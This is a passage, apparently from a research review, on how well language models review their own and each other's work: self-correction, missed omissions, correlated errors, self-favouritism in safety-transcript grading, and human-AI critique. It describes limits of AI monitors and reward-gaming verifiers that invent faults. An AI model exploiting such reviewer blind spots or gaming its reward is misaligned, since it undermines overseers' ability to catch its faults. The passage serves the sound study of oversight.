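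The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, and nobody asked the model to check anything, so it doesn't measure the share of its own errors that a model overlooks. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented those as a user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They missed the rest in both positions, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to do better. Presenting a model's work as someone else's may therefore help it catch only a modest part of what it misses. An explicit request for a review may also have some of the same effect as "Wait", which would leave less to gain from changing the apparent author.

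Researchers disagree about the cause of the blind spot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the role label matters most and that "Wait" is incidental, whereas Tsui found that "Wait" works through a nearly separate route inside the model. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains mathematically how errors propagate, but starts from Tsui's figures. If the label is the main cause, a review in a new session should help, because the work arrives as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this explanation but does not measure the blind spot directly.

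### Training a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to correct their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics problems dropped from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Training it on examples of successful corrections barely helped, because the trained model made different mistakes from those in the examples or learned to leave its answers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts left it with the same habit of not changing its answers, since a model can earn as much reward by giving the best possible first answer and keeping it as by correcting mistakes.

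Their method, SCoRe, blocks that route in two stages. It begins by rewarding the model for a right second attempt while penalising any change in how it makes the first, so that the model can earn more only by revising better. Training then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

```
bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)
```

With α above 1, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a large extra reward, and spoiling a right answer brings an equally large penalty. After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Revising had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before the training and raised it by 4.4 afterwards, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones, partly because there were fewer left to repair. The trained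 model still fixed only about one wrong answer in seven. In programming, repairs accounted for more of the gain, with the share of problems fixed on the second attempt rising from 7.9% to 15.2%.

The outside signal in SCoRe comes from a program that compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. The model needs this signal only during training. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single round of correction, and they caution that later rounds may work less well.

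A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find faults in proofs, including its own, by having its fault-finding checked as well. The loop at the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran as follows:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed).
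2. The team trained a *verifier* to describe the faults in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score.
3. A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's critiques too, and the team used those scores to train a *meta-verifier* that judges whether the reported faults are real. The verifier's reward was now its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
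4. The team trained a *generator* to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on the accuracy of the assessment, so admitting a fault paid better than denying it.
5. The generator's new proofs were harder to check, which made them useful for training the verifier further. To label them, the verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human scoring entirely.

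Before step 4, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The final model both wrote and checked proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation, up to 16 rounds with 64 checks on each proof. Mathematicians, rather than the model, marked the proofs. This is the clearest evidence that repeated self-review can work well without outside help at the time of use.

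The loop relies on the mathematicians' scores in steps 1 and 3, and the automatic labels in step 5 extend this scoring to harder proofs. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks of those labels agreed well with expert judgement. The meta-verifier reduces false alarms, as one would expect of higher-order critique, but it does not catch missed faults, because it is instructed to accept a critique that reports no faults "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Catching missed faults depends on the score comparison in step 2 and on repeated checking. By step 5 there is no human score to compare with, and a proof gets full marks if no check finds a valid fault. If the verifier never detected some type of gap, proofs with that gap would enter its training as examples of good work.

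Some of the faults it finds are omissions, since the scoring rules penalise missing steps. But a missing step in a proof is noticeable because the next line does not follow from the one before, whereas nothing in the text of a server plan shows that it lacks a rule for night-time approvals.

### Noticing what is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find omissions in what should be the easiest case. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The scores below combine recall with the share of reported items that were actually missing, and a perfect score is 100.

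| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Fu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse on three models, inserting foreign lines instead of removing original ones. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Performance on omissions was worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. This is a problem for safety review because a careful safety document is likely to have only a few gaps.

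Their explanation is that *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, has nothing to relate to where a line has been deleted. As evidence, they report that marking each deletion with the words "missing line" raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning from 66.9 to 83.3. But the marker also reveals where the gap is, so the improvement doesn't prove the explanation.

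These are 2025 models, and current ones may do much better. A short program can solve the task perfectly, so an agent that can run a file comparison should solve it easily. Fu and colleagues say that success on AbsenceBench would not be enough to show that a model notices missing reasoning or evidence, because the test supplies the complete original.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed that help. They built 500 pairs of notes of the kind that AI scribes draft from conversations between doctors and patients. Each pair contained a sound note and the same note with one error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A model then read the transcript and scored each note. The researchers measured how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.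 Eight versions of the reviewer achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Two of the versions, run on a model from another family, showed the same gap.

Asking about completeness made the reviewer flag more notes but did not make it much more accurate. The two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more, because it replaced one open question with many closed ones. When this was done in separate steps, it caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt for the whole procedure caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, but only when the model could reason before answering. Without that reasoning, the same prompt scored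 0.55 on the paired test. Even the better method missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions, and both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

Neither study strictly tests self-review, because the reviewers were reading text they had not written. The effect Tsui found therefore cannot explain the reviewers' failures, and a reviewer that no longer treats the work as its own would still have trouble finding omissions.

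### Tests without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether the reviewer was right. For omissions this took considerable work, even in medicine, where a transcript contains everything that was said. Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key, but when they audited 98 notes, every one had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation. In one of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. The researchers therefore built the key from the transcripts. Deciding which facts mattered was also hard. Two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more than chance, though a written rubric improved their agreement a good deal.

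A safety plan has no transcript to check it against. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in legal work. When lawyers search a fixed set of documents for relevant ones, they can measure recall. A newly drafted legal argument has no such set, and the paper concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That goes slightly too far, since an experienced lawyer may notice at once that a leading case is missing.

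*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows formally that a reviewer cannot certify that a list is complete without an outside guarantee that the candidates it named cover everything. Even if it judges every named candidate correctly, two different sets of true items can contain the same named candidates and differ in the items it never named.

Reviewers in that paper's experiments did suggest new candidates. One 72-billion-parameter model proposed an average of 5.46 wrong additions per item. Researchers with an answer key can mark such additions wrong at once, but the team behind a safety plan would have to investigate each one.

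## Experiments with fresh sessions and different models as reviewers

When a model reviews its own plan poorly, the simplest remedy is to choose a reviewer that has less in common with the author. In a paper from October 2026, Song distinguishes five ways to do this. A fresh session gives the reviewer independence of *context*. Independence of *time* means the reviewer looks at the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds. Independence of *role* means it does not answer to the author or build on the author's verdict. The reviewer can also be a different *model*, or have less *information*, seeing the finished work without the request that prompted it.

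A reviewer's role matters because a reviewer that sees an earlier verdict may simply repeat it. In a pilot that Song describes, a worker, a verifier and a director handled the same work in turn. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

Withholding information from the reviewer is more doubtful when the aim is to find omissions. Song argues that a reviewer who can't tick off the requirements has to judge the work on its merits. But if the server company asked for a plan that covers weekends and the draft covers only weekdays, a reviewer who hasn't read the request is unlikely to notice.

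### Ten kinds of review compared

Song tested these ideas on 30 pieces of work in Korean that Claude Opus 4.6 had written: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a passage that a reader could misunderstand, missing functionality, and missing context, meaning that the work ignores something about the setting in which people will use it. Each piece then went through ten kinds of review, three times each, for a total of 900 sessions. Opus did four of the ten kinds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did the other six, each reviewing the work both with and without the original request.

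A program compared each reported problem with the planted errors by location and keywords. Song then scored the reviews with *F1*, a standard measure that combines recall with *precision*, the share of reported problems that are real:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
```

A reviewer that reports eight problems, including two of the five planted errors, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 31%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Song calculated all three for each session and then averaged them, so the F1 values below don't exactly match what you would calculate from the average precision and recall.

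| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
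| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Fresh-session review scored 1.5 points above same-session review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lead came from fewer false alarms, as recall was slightly lower. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh session of Opus was not statistically significant. Of the nine alternatives, only a second pass in the same session differed significantly from fresh-session review, and it was worse.

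The averages hide differences between types of work. On code, a fresh session of Opus did best. On the tutorials, all six cross-model set-ups, with F1 scores of 30% to 42%, beat all four that used Opus, which scored 17% to 25%. A safety plan resembles a tutorial more than a program, which modestly favours cross-model review, though Song did not test whether this pattern was statistically reliable. Different models also raised false alarms of their own. In 136 cases, they wrongly flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, apparently because they had not learned about it in training.

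Pairs of reviews showed a clearer benefit. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant gain. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors in the 29 pieces where both ran successfully, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped mainly because it is a better reviewer, and only partly because it differs from Opus. These figures come from the first of three runs, which was a favourable one. Across all three, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh-session Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

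The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the first run, Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more.

Capture-recapture can badly underestimate how many errors remain, as it does with the same numbers. Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. That estimate implies 17 undiscovered errors, but there were 65.

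Song also measured the overlap between two reviews, meaning the errors both found as a share of the errors either found. Fresh-session reviews by Opus overlapped with each other by 52% and with its same-session reviews by 60%, so starting a new session made no visible difference to which errors it found. Fresh-session Opus reviews overlapped less with those by other models, at 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that drop may be due only to differences in how many errors each model found.

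Giving a model a different viewpoint may change what it finds almost as much as switching to another model. In a smaller study, Song had three models audit two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. Reports from the same model with different viewpoints overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 15% for reports from different models with the same viewpoint. Nobody checked how many of these reports were correct.

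### Missing functionality and missing context

Two of the five types of planted error are close to omissions. The table shows how often each reviewer found them, with wrong facts for comparison. The GPT and Gemini figures are for reviews that included the original request.

| Reviewer | Wrong facts | Missing functionality | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 50% | 20% | 18% |
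| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 40% | 14% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session, work only | 48% | 19% | 13% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session, with request | 41% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 14% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 21% | 26% |

All of these reviewers found wrong facts at least twice as often as missing functionality, although the prompt asked whether anything was missing. Neither a new session nor a new model made much difference to how often they found missing functionality, which even GPT-5.4 overlooked about four times in five. It did stand out on missing context, finding 26% with the request and 31% without it.

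There were only 30 planted errors of each type, and Song did not test these differences for significance. The matching program may also have undercounted the omissions that reviewers caught, because it gave a lot of credit for naming the right line, and a reviewer who notices that a feature is absent may not point to any particular line.

The study has other weaknesses. Opus planted the errors, so the test contains only problems that Opus could generate, and it counted any genuine but unplanted flaw that a reviewer found as a false alarm. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it had access to. He also checked his main comparison against a public collection of errors by older models, where adding a different model's review gained only half a percentage point over a second review by the same model, well within the range of chance. Song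 worked alone, and his earlier studies, which supplied the Opus reviews, have not been peer-reviewed.

### How the case for fresh sessions weakened

Those Opus reviews came from an experiment that Song first published in March 2026. The original version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed that fresh-session review beat both a single same-session review and a fresh session that included the request, and that this ranking held in all three runs. But fresh-session review came first only in the first run, where it scored 37.2% against 25.7% for same-session review. In the second run it trailed, 25.0% to 28.6%.

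The third run had a more serious problem. Song found that 92% of the problems reported in its same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He could not confirm that they were unedited model output, so he excluded them. The advantage of a fresh session over a single same-session review is statistically significant only if that run is included. The remaining Opus records also lack raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified.

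The revised paper still supports a narrower claim, that a second review is better run in a fresh session than in the same one. This comparison is imperfect because the fresh sessions often answered in English and the repeated ones in Korean. Fresh sessions did not do clearly better than a single same-session review, which suggests that presenting work as outside text is not enough to remove the blind spot that Tsui measured.

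Song had also used recursive review on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft. A later session found wrong or invented author names in seven of the draft's 15 references, which the first had not questioned. The published version still contained the false claim about the three runs, as well as two figures attributed to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. The problem with the third run emerged after Song used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check a later manuscript against the raw session records. This reviewer was still a Claude model, but it could compare the manuscript with evidence outside the text.

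Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, also tested whether a second round helps when every review happens in a new session. In one version, the first reviewer asked questions, a new instance of the model answered them as the author, and another instance reviewed the work with the answers in view. In another, a second reviewer started from scratch and Song pooled the two reviews. The scores are higher than in the October table because he used a matching program that handled Korean better.

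| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh-session review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| With a second round after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| With a second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 26.3% |

The 62% rise in false alarms that Song's October paper mentions comes from the round of questions and answers. The paper reports no gain in recall, but the original figures show a gain of about eight percentage points. The second look raised roughly nine new false alarms for each additional error it found.

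Whether that is a bad tradeoff depends on how much harm a missed error could do. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits a team with little time to investigate reports. If a missed hazard could do serious damage, the second review from scratch may be the best option in the table, despite having the lowest F1.

Song recommends running three separate reviews and keeping the findings that appear in at least two. This method scored 39.3%, but it discards any hazard that appears in only one review.

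Some second-round reviewers also drifted from the work to criticising the questions and answers. In one pilot case, three of four new reports were complaints about the author's replies. Telling the reviewer to concentrate on the work reduced the problem only slightly. Higher-order critique carries a similar risk, because each level adds discussion that the next reviewer can criticise instead of the plan.

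### Why different models miss the same problems

Larger studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to 12,032. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

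Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how similar their errors are but not how often they fail together. That frequency is what matters for omissions, because two reviewers who both overlook the night shift have made the same error by definition.

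Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes joint failures into account:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)
             ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often two models with unrelated errors would agree, given their accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. With unrelated errors, they would agree on 82% of the questions: both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5%. For questions with more than two options, different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure uses the probability each model gives to each option.

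Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer will accept the wrong answer because it looks right.

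Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models in groups of similar accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. Similarity increased with accuracy. If the trend continues, developers will rely more on AI reviewers as errors get harder for people to see, while the reviewers become more likely to miss the same errors as the model they review.

The reasons for this trend are uncertain. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of it. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar data for that stage. For instance, the similarity between one Falcon model and one Llama model was 0.04 without this training and 0.17 with it. A different architecture made less difference.

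Another possible explanation is that better training removes each model's individual mistakes first. The remaining errors would then be more likely to come from gaps or misconceptions in the models' shared training text. Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect, since two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question will appear to share a mistake, and accurate models will do this most often.

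Both studies are correlational and use multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, so they don't establish how often current models overlook the same hazard in a plan. Song's experiment is closer to that situation, and its result is less extreme. A different model found some errors that the first had missed, but fewer than it would have if the two models' misses were independent.

### Favouritism towards a model's own work

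A reviewer may also find a problem and judge it too leniently because of who wrote the work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to rate their own text above other text. This matters to developers who use models to assess one another, such as Anthropic, which often has Claude models review transcripts of what other Claude models did during safety tests.

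Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test for this bias. The researchers used transcripts of a small Claude model working as an agent. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The researchers told the reviewing model either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had, and asked it to score how safely the agent behaved. Any consistent difference between the two scores was due to the label.

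Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference in scores was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

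This is good evidence that the label had little influence on the stronger models. It does not show that a model judges its own work as an outsider would, because none of the models tested had written the transcripts. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can favour work that resembles its own even when the work carries no label.

A reviewer can also show little favouritism and still have a large blind spot. Suppose an agent deletes old logs without asking, and the reviewing model doesn't count it as a fault. It might give the transcript nine out of ten under either label, and the measured bias would be zero. In another test, Opus 4.6 scored how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic warns that a model may score well on such a test simply because it reasons like its grader. The favouritism test also relied on unacceptable actions that were visible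 in the transcript, so it doesn't measure whether a reviewer detects when an agent omits a precaution.

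## Experiments comparing human and AI reviewers

An AI critique can also help a person by raising a valid point that they may recognise but had not thought of. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to write and criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid workers then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, some without help and others with eight of the model's critiques on screen. A third of the summaries came from the model, a third from people doing their best, and a third from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

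Workers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They caught 45% of the deliberate flaws, compared with 27% for unassisted workers. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so assistance barely raised the share of invalid criticisms. Many of the additional faults were minor, but assisted workers also found more of the serious ones.

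The biggest gain was in criticisms about coverage, meaning things the summary left out. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' finding that models miss most omissions in medical notes, because a reviewer that catches only a minority of omissions can still add many to a person's list. In both studies, the reviewer had the source text for comparison. Saunders and colleagues also told the workers to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the workers may have missed some problems because they skipped the relevant parts.

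### Recognising a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could describe the flaws it detected. They had trained the same model to judge, yes or no, whether an answer was flawed and to write a critique of it. To compare the two abilities, they used each one to choose between pairs of answers. In the first method, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued both answers, people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw.

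```
gap = quality of answers chosen by verdict
      − quality of answers chosen by critique
```

A positive gap suggests that the model responds to flaws it does not describe. The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about as large in big models as in small ones. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

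They also offer the less interesting explanation that the verdict might rely on clues such as the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor, in which case the model has not detected a specific flaw. Either way, a developer could ask for an overall verdict as well as a list of faults. If a model lists nothing missing from the server plan but still rates it as probably flawed, a person has a reason to look further.

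### People, a model, or both

Two years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors added a subtle bug to each program, described it, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A separate model learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in CriticGPT's training.

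McAleese and colleagues compared contractors alone, CriticGPT alone, and contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into the programs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know the source of each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself.

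Contractors who saw CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone. CriticGPT could also reduce these false alarms by writing shorter critiques, but then it missed more problems. Contractors using CriticGPT balanced false alarms against missed problems better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

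McAleese and colleagues found that people missed so many bugs mainly because contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone. To a lesser extent, the contractors were unfamiliar with particular code libraries and the bugs were difficult. These contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers expected that some people could outperform the models.

The experiment provides less evidence about what people could have added. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom wrote new ones, and they saw its comments before forming their own view of the program. People tend to lean on automated advice. A better test of combining human and AI review would have the person write a list before seeing the model's, then merge the two. For the server plan, this would mean asking the night operator what is missing before showing them the model's three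 suggestions.

CriticGPT also found problems in work that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since CriticGPT had selected the suspicious examples in the first group. Still, a critic that directs people to the right examples is useful even if three quarters of its reports do not lead to a substantially lower rating.

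The programs were short, and each fit in a single file. OpenAI later said that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. It concluded that a code reviewer must be able to search the whole code base and run the code. Users can tell OpenAI's newer reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many findings as possible. The second setting is better for finding omissions, if someone has time to read the results.

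### Recursion with people and with models

Saunders and colleagues suggested training critics of critics as a next step. Wen and colleagues tested the assumption behind that step, that each level of critique is easier than the one below it. Their experiments had people judge people, people judge models, and models judge models.

In the first experiment, the 32 graduates worked through five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Two sets tested reading, one in English and one in Chinese. The others covered school mathematics, visual puzzles, and the reasoning section of China's civil service exam. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each level, and critics could reject both arguments they were shown.

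Higher levels use more labour, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote at a lower level that used the same number of units of work. They counted one person's answer to one question as one unit. A critique requires two answers to compare, so it takes three units in all. A second-order critique requires two answers and two critiques, so it takes five, and a third-order critique takes seven. The last two columns below show votes that used as many units as a second-order critique.

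| Test | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

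Second-order critique beat a vote among plain answers in every test, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. It also beat a baseline in which the critic adopts the majority view of the levels below without adding any analysis, so the participants were contributing something beyond that view.

The second level has a smaller advantage when compared with a vote among first-order critiques. It leads by 4 points in mathematics and by fewer than two questions out of 64 in each of the other four tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from simply having people compare two answers. Someone with enough labour available could have collected more first-order critiques and done nearly as well.

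Wen and colleagues also recorded how long each step took and how confident people felt:

| Test | Minutes: answer | Critique | Second-order | Confidence: answer | Critique | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 18.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| School mathematics | 14.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 3.20 | 3.86 | 3.98 |
| Chinese reading | 17.8 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
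| Visual puzzles | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 3.89 | 4.21 | 4.31 |
| Civil service exam | 16.3 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.03 |

The person at the top usually needed less time, except in mathematics, and was more accurate and at least as confident. That supports the claim that the task gets easier for that person. The times don't include the work of the four people below.

Two of the tests included a third level of critique. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best equal-effort votes. The third-order critics took about 14 minutes in both tests, and their confidence again rose slightly.

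In the second experiment, people judged answers and critiques from two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The questions were harder, and people working alone did worse on them than the models did. The table gives people's accuracy at each level and, in brackets, the model's own accuracy on the material they were judging.

| Test and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
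|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

People were more accurate than the material they judged in ten of the twelve comparisons, although the models were better at answering the questions. This is encouraging for human oversight, but the evidence for going to higher levels is weaker. In three of the four rows, people were less accurate at the third level than at the second, and in the fourth their accuracy dipped at the second level. If each test again had 64 questions, most of these changes amount to one to three questions and could easily be chance. Time fell clearly in English but not consistently in mathematics.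 Wen and colleagues do not report an equal-effort vote for this experiment, so a vote among several model answers might have done as well.

The experiment also excluded every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This made sense for its purpose, because such questions give the critics nothing to compare. But the questions a model always gets wrong are its blind spots, and the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed them.

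When models did all the work, they mostly struggled to beat the first answers with critiques and higher-order critiques, across a range of models and five public question sets. Wen and colleagues then looked at harder questions, which a model answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On a test of common misconceptions, the first critique raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, from 24.7% to 40.0%, but accuracy at the next two levels was 34.7% and 37.3%. In competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B improved at every level, but only from 31.7% to 35.9% overall. Because the researchers chose these questions for their low first scores, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

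The breakdown by what the critic had in front of it is more informative:

| Material judged | Gemma: first, second and third level | Qwen: first, second and third level |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% |

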